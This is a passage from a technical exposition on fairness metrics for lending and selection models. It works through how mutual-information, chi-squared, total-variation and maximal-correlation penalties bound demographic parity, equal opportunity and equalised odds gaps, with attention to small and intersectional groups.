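This violation is weighted by the group's share, so for the 1% group it is 0.01 × 0.396, or about 0.004. Under the definition, a group of share p_a can deviate from the overall rate by up to γ/p_a, so at γ = 0.01 a group of 1% or less can never violate it.

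The L∞ violation that Lowy and colleagues bound by √χ² in their Lemma 3 is of this kind, and it is also about 0.004 in the example. But in their demographic parity experiments, they report a different quantity under nearly the same name, the largest unweighted distance |q_a − q|, which is 0.396 here. The bound without a factor for group size therefore does not apply to the quantity they report, which is about 100 times larger in the example.

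### For and against weighting by share

Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows a model to ignore very small groups. They accept this because rates in small groups are hard to estimate. Among 10,000 applicants, the 1% group has about 100 members. If its approval rate is 10%, the standard error on that rate is 3 percentage points. Multiplying by the group's 1% share reduces the error on the weighted violation to 0.0003. Kearns and colleagues prove that a sample can estimate the weighted violations of all groups at once to within ε. The sample size needed grows with 1/ε² and with the complexity of the models and groups considered, but does not depend on the size of the smallest group.

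They also point out that nobody can demand parity for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong. *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (2023) describes the weighting as a guard against this kind of overfitting, but adds that discrimination against a small subgroup then goes unfairly overlooked. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) objects that small groups are often the disadvantaged ones. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) warns that the definition may fail to protect small subgroups even when they are treated very unequally.

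The objection seems stronger than the defence, because the discount remains however much data the lender has. Among a million applicants, the 1% group has 10,000 members, and the standard error on its approval rate is 0.3 percentage points. The lender knows the group's approval rate almost exactly, yet the weighted violation is still 0.004. Uncertainty about a small group is a reason to report a wide interval around its gap, not to divide the gap by a hundred.

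An auditor can report both kinds of measure. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a measure adapted from Kearns and colleagues for overall disparities, and differential fairness for the worst-case gap between groups. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proposed differential fairness, which compares groups by the ratio of their rates without weighting them by size.

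### Changing the weights in the penalty

A lender that wants its penalty to cover small groups can compute mutual information as if all K groups were equally large. Each group gets a weight of 1/K, and the plain average of the groups' approval rates replaces the overall rate. Write Ĩ for the result. The gap itself does not depend on shares, so the bound for two particular groups applies with both shares set to 1/K:

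Δ ≤ √( K Ĩ )

In the example, the plain average of 10% and 50% is 30%, and Ĩ is about 0.102 nats, 28 times the ordinary mutual information. The bound on the gap is 0.45. Calculating it no longer requires the group sizes, only the number of groups, K. Keeping Ĩ at or below Δ²/K guarantees a gap of at most Δ. Zheng and Li's InfoCensor penalises Ĩ.

This weighting makes the penalty estimate noisier, because each record from the 1% group now counts 99 times as much as any other record, and about half of all random batches of 64 applicants contain nobody from the group. Monnier and colleagues estimate their penalty from such batches and say that each batch must be large enough to include members of every subgroup.

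Equal weights correct for unequal group sizes, but not for a large number of groups. Suppose a population has 100 groups of 1% each, and the lender approves 10% of one group and 50% of each of the others. The shares are already equal, so Ĩ equals I, which is 0.0036 as before. The penalty is still small because it averages the one badly treated group with 99 others.

Taking the largest mutual information over all possible sets of shares solves both problems. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity, C. One possible set of shares puts half the weight on each of two chosen groups and none on the rest. For two equal groups Δ² ≤ 2I, and C is at least as large as this I, so for any pair of groups

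Δ ≤ √( 2C )

The bound does not include the group sizes or the number of groups. The table compares the three versions in both populations. The true gap is 0.40 in every row.

| Population | Weights in the penalty | Value (nats) | Ceiling on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% | true shares | 0.0036 | 0.43 |
| 1% and 99% | equal | 0.102 | 0.45 |
| 1% and 99% | worst case | 0.102 | 0.45 |
| 100 groups of 1% | true shares (already equal) | 0.0036 | 0.60 |
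| 100 groups of 1% | worst case | 0.102 | 0.45 |

A lender can also penalise the gap itself, or a quantity that bounds it directly, instead of an information measure. One such quantity is the sum of the unweighted distances, Σ_a |q_a − q|, which is never smaller than the gap between any two groups. Monnier and colleagues computed this sum for models they trained with a mutual-information penalty on census records, divided into 20 groups by sex and race. At the strongest setting in their comparison, the mutual information was 0.0045 and the sum was 0.191, which limits the gap to 19 percentage points. The bound from mutual information would be 30 points if the 20 groups were equal in size, and looser if they were not.

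Raising the penalty from half strength to this setting reduced the mutual information from 0.029 by a factor of more than six, but reduced the sum from 0.610 by a factor of only three. We would expect roughly this difference when the penalty measures squared distances and the sum measures unsquared distances.

Penalising a maximum is harder than penalising an average, because only the worst-off group or pair matters at each training step, and a different one may be worst off at the next. Kearns and colleagues treat training as a game between a Learner, which chooses models, and an Auditor, which looks for the group with the largest violation. They prove that one version of the game converges in a polynomial number of steps, provided the players have an algorithm that solves certain classification problems optimally. However, their Auditor maximises the share-weighted violation, so the game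 avoids averaging over groups but still gives small groups less weight. To protect the 1% group, the Auditor would have to maximise |q_a − q| without weighting it by group share.

### The pull towards the majority's rate

Closing the gap does not alone determine which approval rate the groups end up sharing. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024) prove in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* that, under certain assumptions, this rate is close to the majority's.

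The reason is that the prediction loss also weights each group by its share of the population. Suppose 80% of applicants belong to a group in which half would repay, and 20% to a group in which 30% would. A perfectly accurate lender would approve 50% and 30%. If it must approve the same fraction c of both groups, it makes errors on at least |0.5 − c| of the first group and |0.3 − c| of the second. The minimum total error is 16% of all applicants at c = 0.3, 10% at c = 0.4 and 4% at c = 0.5. The lender therefore reaches parity with the fewest errors by keeping the majority's approval rate at 50% and raising the minority's to 50%. In general, the best c is the median of the groups' repayment rates, weighted by group size, and this equals the majority's rate whenever one group has more than half the population.

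Their first theorem quantifies this for a constraint on the unweighted differences between each group's predictions and the overall predictions. Let the majority's share be ½ + δ, and let ε be the limit on the sum of these differences. In the most accurate model that meets the limit, the total variation distance between any group's predictions and the majority's true labels is at most (½ + 1/(4δ))ε. When ε = 0, every group's predictions have the same distribution as the majority's true labels.

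For mutual information, their second theorem gives a weaker result. If I ≤ ε, then

Σ_a p_a TV( P(Ŷ | A=a), P(Y | majority) ) ≤ ( ½ + 1/(4δ) ) √(2ε)

The left-hand side of the bound is an average over groups, weighted by their shares. With a limit of 0.0036 nats, the right-hand side is about 0.086. A group with a 1% share can add at most 0.01 to the average, even if its distance from the majority is as large as possible, so the theorem does not restrict how the model treats that group. For chi-squared dependence, the left-hand side is the same kind of average, and the larger of ε and √ε replaces √(2ε) on the right.

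The theorems assume that features and group together determine the true label, and that the learner can choose any randomised rule. Lei and colleagues relax the first assumption but could not check the replacement condition on their data. The analysis also covers only losses that count errors, not the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise in training.

Their experiments support the same conclusion in more ordinary conditions. They sampled two standard datasets so that one group made up 80% of the records. In COMPAS, which contains criminal defendants' records labelled by whether the person reoffended within two years, the larger group was non-Caucasian defendants. In the census data, it was men. The table shows results for neural networks trained with a smoothed estimate of the demographic parity difference as the penalty.

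| Data and training | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Negative predictions, majority | Negative predictions, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no penalty | 68.0% | 28.7 | 46.0% | 74.7% |
| COMPAS, penalty | 66.8% | 2.7 | 46.3% | 49.0% |
| COMPAS, penalty and SA-DRO | 66.0% | 0.9 | 61.6% | 62.5% |
| Census, no penalty | 85.1% | 18.3 | 74.0% | 92.3% |
| Census, penalty | 83.2% | 2.3 | 75.0% | 77.3% |
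| Census, penalty and SA-DRO | 82.5% | 1.2 | 83.4% | 84.6% |

On COMPAS, the penalty moved the minority's rate by almost 26 points and the majority's by 0.3 points. This penalty does not weight groups by size, so using equal weights in the penalty alone would not stop the minority's rate from moving more.

A mutual-information penalty had a more extreme effect on a network that predicted gender from photographs of celebrities. The protected attribute was hair colour, and 80% of the people in the sample were blond. The penalty raised the share of the non-blond minority labelled as female from 57.3% to 98.8%, while accuracy over the whole sample stayed almost the same.

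Lei and colleagues propose a remedy called SA-DRO, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case over a range of possible populations. In SA-DRO the populations differ in their group shares. An adversary raises the weight of whichever groups make the objective worse, within a set distance of the true shares, and the model minimises the result. As the table shows, the groups' rates then meet roughly halfway between their original values, and accuracy falls by less than one point. SA-DRO changes where the rates meet but provides no new bound on the gap between them. With a different penalty, on the Rényi correlation, the gap on the census records was 1.9 points without SA-DRO and 2.1 with it.

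The pull can also make cooperation unattractive. Lei and colleagues split census records among four clients that trained a model jointly, one with 80% women and three with 20%. Under a parity penalty, the joint model was 74.8% accurate for the first client, while a fair model trained only on that client's records was 79.0% accurate. SA-DRO raised the joint model's accuracy for that client to 79.3%.

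### Intersections of attributes

A group's share of applicants shrinks fastest when the group is defined by several attributes at once. If 10% of applicants belong to an ethnic minority, half are women and a fifth are over 60, and these attributes are independent, then minority women over 60 make up 1% of applicants, as small a share as the group in the main example. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, and even if all were equally common, guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points would require reducing the mutual information to about 0.0000024 nats.

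Penalising dependence on each attribute separately can miss gaps between groups defined by more than one attribute. Kearns and colleagues give an example in which race and sex are independent, each with two equally common values, and a model approves exactly the black men and the white women. It approves half of men, half of women, half of black applicants and half of white applicants, so its decision has zero mutual information with race and zero with sex. The mutual information between the decision and both attributes together is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the largest value possible for a yes-or-no decision.

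Milder versions of this occur in real data. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), a case study of government data, measured differences in prediction error one attribute at a time and found very little bias against people in its "Africa" category. When it combined attributes, the same people had the highest mean error of any intersectional subgroup.

Kang and colleagues therefore penalise mutual information with the whole list of attributes. They prove that if the output is independent of the full list, it is also independent of any part of it. When the mutual information is above zero, the data-processing inequality shows that dropping attributes from the list cannot increase it. However, the same value gives a weaker guarantee for smaller groups. A joint mutual information of 0.0036 nats keeps the gap between men and women at or below 8.5 points if each makes up half of applicants, but it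 allows a gap of up to 43 points between a 1% intersection and everyone else.

The unweighted worst-case gap does not weaken in this way. Women's approval rate is an average of the rates of the intersectional groups they belong to, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If the rates of all intersectional groups are within Δ of each other, so are the rates of the broader groups made by dropping attributes. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* proves the equivalent property for differential fairness and notes that the share-weighted definition lacks it. An auditor who uses the share-weighted definition must therefore also check the broader groups. With ten yes-or-no attributes, that means checking 59,048 groups instead of 1,024.

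Noise is also worst at this level. The error bound in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* contains a sum of reciprocals like 1/p_a + 1/p_b, but with the number of records in each group instead of the group's share. According to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026), the developers of differential fairness reduced the noise by adding a Dirichlet prior, which pulls the estimates for very small subgroups towards a default value. Monnier and colleagues found that their penalty worked slightly less well for equal opportunity than for demographic parity on the census records, particularly for non-white subgroups, because only people with high incomes count towards equal opportunity.

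Finding the worst group can be hard when there are too many to list. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for a group with a large share-weighted violation is as hard as predicting the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone, which is a standard learning problem. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient method solves that problem in every case. In practice, they used ordinary linear regression to search for such groups in a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes. The models they trained had approximately equal false-positive rates, in the share-weighted sense, across the groups they considered.

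## Bounds for equal opportunity and equalised odds

The careless lender described earlier had equal approval rates, so a penalty on I(Ŷ;A) would be zero despite the large equal opportunity gap. The same can happen when a lender is equally careful with both groups. Suppose a lender has two groups of 100 applicants, and 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second would repay. The lender approves 40 people in each group, giving priority to those who would repay. In the first group, all 40 loans go to people who would repay, and the other 20 who would repay are refused. In the second group, all 20 who would repay get a loan, and so do 20 who would default.

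Both approval rates are 40%, so the mutual information between approval and group is zero. But the true-positive rates are 67% and 100%, an equal opportunity gap of 33 percentage points. Comparing accuracy would not reveal this gap either, because the lender makes 20 mistakes in each group.

Conversely, a perfect predictor has no equal opportunity or equalised odds gap, but it can have a demographic parity gap. Here that gap is 40 points and the mutual information is 0.086 nats, so a penalty on I(Ŷ;A) would push the model towards making mistakes.

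A lender cannot fix this by driving both kinds of dependence to zero. Let b_a be the share of group a that would repay. If equalised odds holds exactly, both groups have the same true-positive rate t and the same false-positive rate f, and group a's approval rate is b_a t + (1 − b_a) f. For two groups, the demographic parity gap is then

Δ_DP = |b_1 − b_2| × |t − f|

When the groups' repayment rates differ, this is zero only if t = f, in which case the decision is statistically independent of whether people repay.

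Hardt and colleagues found that a parity rule overcorrected in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. Under a single cut-off for everyone, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than others who would not default. Separate cut-offs that equalised the groups' approval rates reversed this gap, making black people who would not default more likely to qualify.

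### From conditional mutual information to the gaps

The matching measure for equalised odds is conditional mutual information:

I(Ŷ;A|Y) = Σ_y P(Y=y) I(Ŷ;A|Y=y)

For a representation of the data, *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) uses this quantity for equalised odds and only its Y = 1 term for equal opportunity. *FR-Train* (2020) does the same for a model's predictions. It also proves that I(Ŷ;A|Y) equals H(A|Y), the uncertainty about the group once the label is known, plus the highest average log-likelihood an adversary can reach when guessing the group from the decision and the label.

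The step to a bound is short. As Luo and colleagues point out, the equal opportunity gap is simply the demographic parity gap among people with Y = 1. The earlier two-group bound therefore applies inside that class:

Δ_EOpp ≤ √( I(Ŷ;A|Y=1) / (2π₁(1−π₁)) )

Here π₁ is one group's share of the positives, which can differ a good deal from its share of applicants. In the opening example, the groups are equally large, but 60 of the 80 people who would repay are in the first group, so π₁ is 0.75.

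Often only the total I(Ŷ;A|Y) is available. None of its terms is negative, so P(Y=1) I(Ŷ;A|Y=1) can be at most the total, and

Δ_EOpp ≤ √( I(Ŷ;A|Y) / (2 P(Y=1) π₁(1−π₁)) )

The same argument with Y = 0 bounds the difference in false-positive rates, and the larger of the two bounds covers the equalised odds gap. The two differences cannot both be at their limits, however. Writing Δ_y for the difference in class y and π_y for one group's share of that class, the derivation gives

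Σ_y P(Y=y) π_y(1−π_y) Δ_y² ≤ I(Ŷ;A|Y)/2

so whatever one class uses up is no longer available to the other.

In the opening example, the conditional mutual information is 0.079 nats, so it captures the problem that I(Ŷ;A) misses. It gives a loose bound of 73 points on a true gap of 33 points. The mutual information given Y = 1 alone is 0.085 nats, which gives a tighter bound of 48 points.

With more than two groups, the bound depends on r_a, the share of all applicants who belong to group a and would repay. For any two groups a and b, the difference in true-positive rates is at most √((1/r_a + 1/r_b) I(Ŷ;A|Y)/2). If group a makes up 5% of applicants and a fifth of its members would repay, r_a is 1%.

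The conditioning variable has to be the label. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) instead measures dependence between outcome and group given the features X, and notes that outcomes can be independent of the group given X while the parity gap is large. The problem is worse for decisions, because I(Ŷ;A|X) is always zero for a model that does not take A as an input. Once the features are fixed, the group cannot affect the decision. Suppose 80% of men and 40% of women live in one district, and a lender approves everyone there and nobody elsewhere. Then I(Ŷ;A|X) is zero, but the approval rates differ by 40 percentage points.

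### When only 10% of labels are positive

Consider a selective training programme in which 10% of applicants would succeed. Two groups each make up half of the applicants who would succeed and half of those who would not. Of the applicants who would succeed, the programme admits 80% in the first group and 50% in the second, an equal opportunity gap of 30 percentage points. Of those who would not, it admits 7% in each group.

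Within the positive class the mutual information is 0.0507 nats. Multiplied by that class's 10% share, it adds only 0.0051 to the total, and the other class adds nothing. The bound from the total is

√( 0.0051 / (2 × 0.1 × 0.25) ) ≈ 0.32

which is close to the true gap. But someone who saw a conditional mutual information of 0.0051 and used the demographic parity formula would conclude that the gap was at most 10 points. The auditor's value of 0.02 nats, which limits the demographic parity gap to 20 points for equal groups, limits the equal opportunity gap here only to 63.

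Now suppose that, among people who would not succeed, the programme admits 10% of the first group and 4% of the second. The mutual information within this class is only 0.0071 nats, but the class makes up 90% of applicants, so it contributes 0.0064 to the total. This 6-point difference in false-positive rates adds more to the penalty than the 30-point difference in true-positive rates. The total is now 0.0115, and the bound on the equal opportunity gap rises from 32 to 48 points, even though the programme treats the positive class the same as before.

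This is why a lender or programme that cares about equal opportunity does better to penalise the Y = 1 term alone. That term stays at 0.0507 nats whatever happens among the negatives, so its bound stays at 32 points. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points requires reducing the Y = 1 term to 0.00125 nats, or the total to 0.000125 nats.

This problem affects training as well as auditing. Closing the 6-point difference removes 56% of the total penalty but leaves the equal opportunity gap at 30 points, so a model trained on the total can reduce its penalty mostly through the Y = 0 class. Using only the Y = 1 term also has drawbacks, because it ignores false positives and uses only a tenth of the records.

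### The chi-squared versions

Lowy and colleagues define chi-squared dependence for all three criteria at once, in Appendix B of the FERMI paper. They choose a set of "advantaged" label values, measure chi-squared dependence between decision and group within each, and average the results using the labels' relative frequencies. If the set contains every label, the measure matches equalised odds:

χ²(Ŷ;A|Y) = Σ_y P(Y=y) χ²(Ŷ;A|Y=y)

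If the set contains only Y = 1, it matches equal opportunity. Conditioning on a constant gives back the demographic parity version.

Within the positive class, the exact identity for two groups carries over. With t for the overall true-positive rate,

Δ_EOpp = √( t(1−t) χ²(Ŷ;A|Y=1) / (π₁(1−π₁)) )

For the same reason as before, replacing the Y = 1 term with the total and dividing by P(Y=1) turns the identity into an upper bound. For the training programme with differences in both classes, the true gap is 30 points, and the four measures give the following upper bounds on it.

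| Measure | Value | Ceiling on the equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional mutual information, both classes | 0.0115 | 48 |
| Mutual information, Y = 1 only | 0.0507 | 32 |
| Conditional chi-squared, both classes | 0.0223 | 45 |
| Chi-squared, Y = 1 only | 0.0989 | 30 (exact) |

Restricting the measure to the right class matters much more here than the choice between mutual information and chi-squared.

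Lowy and colleagues' own result for equal opportunity, Lemma 9, is looser. It bounds the largest distance between any group's true-positive rate and the overall rate by √χ² divided by the smallest group's share among the positives. For the programme, the bound is 63 points and the true distance is 15. When there are several advantaged labels, the lemma bounds only the average violation across them, not the violation for any particular label.

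### What an average over label classes controls

Xu, in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, argues for conditional mutual information as the measure of equalised odds, which Xu calls separation, because it limits what any auditor can detect. The result, Theorem 2.5, concerns tests: a function h of the model's output and a function g of the group. A test might ask whether the score exceeds 0.7 and whether the applicant is a woman over 60. If neither function ever exceeds 1 in absolute value, then

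Σ_y P(Y=y) |Cov( h(Ŷ), g(A) | Y=y )| ≤ √( 2 I(Ŷ;A|Y) )

One number therefore covers every such test, including ones the auditor has not thought of yet.

The proof starts with a single label class, where covariance measures how far the joint distribution of output and group is from the product of their separate distributions. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance, which gives a limit of √(2 I(Ŷ;A|Y=y)) for each class. Averaging over the classes and applying Jensen's inequality gives the theorem.

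Xu states the theorem only for h and g that average zero within every label class. This requirement is too strict to be useful for a yes-or-no decision and label, because a function of the decision can average zero among both repayers and defaulters only if it is zero everywhere or the lender approves both groups at the same rate. The inequality above holds without this requirement, because the class-by-class argument bounds the covariance of any bounded tests.

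It also matters that the tests are bounded. Xu shows that no similar limit holds for correlation, which divides the covariance by the two standard deviations. If two identical binary variables take one value 1% of the time, their correlation is 1, but √(2I) is 0.33.

To connect the theorem with the gaps, we can code approval and refusal as +1 and −1, and the two groups the same way. The covariance within a class is then 4π_y(1−π_y)Δ_y, which equals Δ_y if the groups are equally large in that class. For the training programme, the left-hand side is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.4 points and the right-hand side is 15 points, so the inequality holds. The 30-point gap contributes only 3 points to the average because its class has a weight of 0.1.

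Conditional mutual information can therefore be small despite a large gap when a label class is rare, just as it can when a group is small. Suppose 1% of applicants would succeed, and the programme admits all of them in one group and none in the other. If the groups are the same size and are admitted at the same rate among the other 99%, the conditional mutual information is 0.01 × ln 2, or 0.0069 nats, although the equal opportunity gap is 100 percentage points.

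Xu's proof bounds each class separately before averaging, and these separate bounds give a better guarantee in this situation. An auditor who has the separate values I(Ŷ;A|Y=y) should report them instead of their average. The "EO-gap" in Xu's results is the mean of the differences in false-positive and false-negative rates. For the training programme, that would be 18 points, while the equalised odds gap, which is the larger of the two differences, is 30.

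### What separation costs

Xu also asks how much utility a model must give up to satisfy equalised odds. Xu measures utility by I(Ŷ;Y), the information the output carries about the label, and the violation of equalised odds by I(Ŷ;A|Y). These two quantities place each model on a plane, where the frontier shows the highest utility available at each level of violation.

The frontier for deterministic models can be irregular. By Theorem 2.2, the randomised frontier is the concave closure of the deterministic one, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. Randomising means drawing a model at random for each applicant and treating the draw as part of the output. By the chain rule for mutual information, both utility and violation are then averages over the models drawn. For example, an equal mixture of a model with utility 0.30 and violation 0.04 and one with utility 0.20 and violation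 zero has utility 0.25 and violation 0.02. Mixtures of two models can get arbitrarily close to any point on the randomised frontier. Because this frontier is concave, each further reduction in violation of the same size lowers utility by at least as much as the one before.

Counting the random draw of a model as part of the output can change the measured dependence. Suppose one model has true-positive rates of 60% and 40% for two equal groups, and another has 40% and 60%. If each applicant is assessed by one of the two models, drawn at random with equal probability, half the qualified people in both groups are approved, and an auditor who sees only the decisions finds no gap. Xu's measure still gives 0.020 nats within the positive class, because each applicant faces a model that favours one group. By the data-processing inequality, the value that includes the draw is never smaller than the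 value for the decisions alone, so a bound calculated with the draw included covers both cases.

There is no trade-off that holds for all data. Utility and violation add up to the information that the output carries about label and group together, and in some cases all of it can go to utility. Theorem 2.8 gives conditions under which perfect separation does limit utility:

1. Among people with the same label, the features X are independent of the group.
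2. Every group occurs with every label.

Under these conditions, the most useful model with I(Ŷ;A|Y) = 0 is no better and no worse than the best model that ignores A. It is no worse because the first condition makes any function of the features independent of the group within a label class. It is no better because, as Xu shows, a perfectly separated model has the same relationship to the label as a version of itself that treats every applicant as a member of one fixed group.

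To see the limit in an extreme case, take the opening example's repayment rates of 60% and 20%, and suppose the features are pure noise. A model that ignores the group gives no information about repayment. A model that approves everyone in the first group and nobody in the second has a utility of 0.086 nats, but its violation is 0.61 nats and its equalised odds gap is 100 points.

The second condition is needed to rule out shortcuts. If group and label always coincide, a model that predicts the label from the group is perfectly accurate, and its predictions are independent of the group conditional on the label.

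The first condition is strong, and Xu acknowledges that raw data may not meet it. A postal address can indicate race even among people who repay, so a model that ignores A can still violate equalised odds. For such data, Xu suggests training one model with A and one without it, then drawing a line through their points. If both points lie on the frontier, concavity implies that the line, extended towards lower violations, stays on or above the frontier. The line's slope then estimates the minimum loss in performance for each further unit of reduction in the violation.

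Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint*, start from the same first condition. They look for the representation that carries the most information about the label, subject to zero conditional mutual information with the group and a limit on how much of the original data it retains. Since their representation uses the features alone, the condition already guarantees equalised odds, so the equalised odds constraint rules nothing out. The fairness limit that does restrict the design is the additional pointwise limit on the mix of groups described earlier. When that limit is tight, squared distances approximate mutual information well, and the design problem reduces largely to finding a singular vector of a matrix.

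### MIFair's template for other criteria

Moving from demographic parity to equal opportunity changed only which people the mutual information was calculated over. Monnier and colleagues generalise this in MIFair. They choose a "benefit" variable B, calculated from the decision and the true label, and penalise I(A;B), either over everyone or within a label class. They apply this template to five criteria.

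| Criterion | Benefit variable | People covered | Rate compared between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | the decision | everyone | approval rate |
| Equal opportunity | the decision | Y = 1 | true-positive rate |
| Predictive equality | the decision | Y = 0 | false-positive rate |
| Equalised odds | the decision | each label class separately | both of the above |
| Overall accuracy equality | whether the decision matches the label | everyone | accuracy |

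For a two-valued benefit and two groups, the bound √(I/(2π(1−π))) applies to every row except equalised odds, where π is one group's share of the people covered. It applies this widely because the proof does not depend on the variable being an approval. The opening example meets the first and last criteria exactly but fails the other three, so a guarantee for one row does not imply a guarantee for another.

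For equalised odds, Monnier and colleagues add the two classes with weights of the user's choice:

λ₀ I(Ŷ;A|Y=0) + λ₁ I(Ŷ;A|Y=1)

Setting each weight to its class's frequency gives ordinary conditional mutual information, while setting both weights to 1 stops rare labels from counting less. If the weighted sum equals ι, the equal opportunity gap is at most √(ι/(2λ₁π₁(1−π₁))), in which the frequency of positives no longer appears. For the training programme with differences in both classes, setting both weights to 1 gives a weighted sum of 0.058 and a bound of 34 points, compared with 48 points under the frequency weights.

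Monnier and colleagues suggest dividing each value by the entropy of the benefit variable to compare criteria on one scale. Like Kamishima and colleagues' normalised index, the result is hard to read as a gap. For example, the programme's 30-point gap becomes 0.08.

None of the five criteria conditions on the decision. Conditioning on it would give I(Y;A|Ŷ), which is zero when repayment rates are the same in every group, both among approved applicants and among refused ones. In the opening example, 100% of the first group's borrowers repay but only 50% of the second's, so this measure would be positive.

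### Labels that carry their own bias

In every bound that includes Y, Y is the label recorded in the data. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each contain 50 people who would repay, but the records wrongly list 20 of the second group's 50 as defaulters. A model that reproduces the records approves 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second. I(Ŷ;A|Y) is then zero and there is no equalised odds gap relative to the recorded labels, but the true-positive rates relative to who would actually repay are 100% and 60%.

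Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage that equalised odds always permits a perfect predictor. When the labels are faulty, however, this also lets a model reproduce the faults without penalty. Monnier and colleagues point out that ordinary training reproduces any bias in the data, and that losing some accuracy on such data may even be desirable. In this example, a demographic parity penalty does detect the difference, at 0.021 nats, which is a reason to keep measuring that penalty when the labels are in doubt.

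Even when labels are accurate, someone has to choose which outcome they record. In the credit-score data, Hardt and colleagues count people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. At a common cut-off score of 620, the risk of default by this definition is 18%, but the risk of default on an individual new loan is about 2%. Equal true-positive rates for one of these labels do not imply equal rates for the other.

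Another limit is that true-positive rates and conditional mutual information cannot always show why a score depends on group membership, even when the label is accurate and well chosen. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations with identical joint distributions of label, group and score. In the first, the most accurate score adds a direct adjustment for group membership to a feature such as a driving record. In the second, the most accurate score is a person's wealth, which determines the chance of repayment and happens to differ between groups. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, but the conditional mutual information is the same for both. A cut-off at a score of 1 also gives the same true-positive rates in both situations, 84% for one group and 16% for the other.

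## What other dependence measures do and do not bound

Some dependence measures don't depend on group sizes, so they bound the gap as well for a small group as for a large one. Others can be close to zero for a lender's scores even when a decision based on those scores treats the groups completely differently. The bounds here are for the demographic parity gap. As with mutual information, calculating a measure only among people with Y = 1 bounds the equal opportunity gap instead.

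### Total variation between groups

The total variation distance between two groups' score distributions is the largest difference between the shares of each group that fall in any one set of scores. If a decision is based on the score alone, the gap in approval rates therefore can't exceed this distance. Approving exactly the scores that are more common in one group than in the other always produces a gap equal to it. In the earlier example, the three score bands held 20%, 40% and 40% of one group and 40%, 20% and 40% of the other. The total variation distance is 0.2, and a lender that approves only the middle band approves 40% of the first group and 20% of the second.

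The total variation distance between two groups' distributions equals the largest gap any decision can produce, whatever the sizes of the groups. With more than two groups, the largest possible gap equals the largest total variation distance between any two of them.

*Picture the Epsilon* (2026), a paper on image privacy, gives an equivalent definition of total variation (TV) in terms of guessing. If an auditor sees a score and guesses which of two groups the applicant belongs to, the auditor's error rates in the two groups add up to at least 1 − TV, and the best possible guesser reaches this minimum. So if an auditor trains a classifier whose error rates add up to 0.7, some decision based on the score must have a gap of at least 30 percentage points.

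A penalty named "total variation" may measure something else. Baharlouei and colleagues include one among their six divergences, but they compare the joint distribution of decision and group with the product of their marginals. For a yes-or-no decision this gives

V = Σ_a p_a |q_a − q|

which weights each group by its share. For two groups, V equals 2π(1−π)Δ. When the lender approves 10% of a 1% group and 50% of everyone else, V is 0.008, while the total variation between the groups is 0.40. For two groups among many, the gap is at most V(1/p_a + 1/p_b)/2. This bound grows in proportion to 1/p_a as a group shrinks, whereas the mutual information bound grows only with its square root.

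Total variation is awkward to calculate from continuous scores, because two samples with no score in common have a total variation distance of 1 even if both come from the same distribution. Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Pati (2023) face a similar problem in *Robust probabilistic inference via a constrained transport metric* when they compare a continuous distribution with a set of data points. They rule out total variation, Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared divergence, and use a version of the Wasserstein distance instead.

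### Maximal correlation

Maximal correlation, or Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) correlation, is the Rényi correlation ρ from the discussion of FERMI. In symbols, with f and g ranging over all functions:

ρ(Ŷ,A) = max over f, g of Corr( f(Ŷ), g(A) )

To get a bound on the gap, let f be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and let g be 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else. Write q_rest for the approval rate among everyone else. The covariance of f and g is p_a(1−p_a)(q_a − q_rest), and their standard deviations are √(q(1−q)) and √(p_a(1−p_a)). Their correlation cannot exceed ρ, so

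|q_a − q_rest| ≤ ρ √( q(1−q) / (p_a(1−p_a)) )

For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, the two sides are equal. With more groups, comparing group a directly with group b gives

|q_a − q_b| ≤ ρ √( q(1−q) (1/p_a + 1/p_b) )

Group shares affect ρ as much as they affect chi-squared dependence. In the example with the 1% group, ρ is only 0.08 although the gap is 40 points. A theorem in *Rényi Fair Inference* helps explain this. For a yes-or-no decision, ρ² is the fraction of the variance in decisions that group membership explains in a least-squares fit. In the example, this fraction is 0.6% because 99% of applicants belong to the same group.

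Any decision based on a score is a function of that score, so the maximal correlation ρ(R,A) bounds the gap for all such decisions. It can give a tighter bound here than chi-squared dependence, because χ² is the sum of several squared correlations and ρ² is only the largest of them. With ten groups and a detailed score, χ² can be up to nine times ρ², which makes its bound on the gap up to three times as large.

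Maximal correlation also works for attributes such as age that have no natural groups. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, proposed it as a fairness measure partly to avoid cutting such attributes into bands. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) also recommends it for continuous and discrete data. A person's age band is a function of their age, so one value of ρ bounds the gap for every possible band. Suppose the maximal correlation between score and age is 0.1, and the lender uses the score to approve half of all applicants. The gap in approval rates between an age band and everyone else is then at most about 17 points if the band contains 10% of applicants, and at most about 50 points if it contains 1%.

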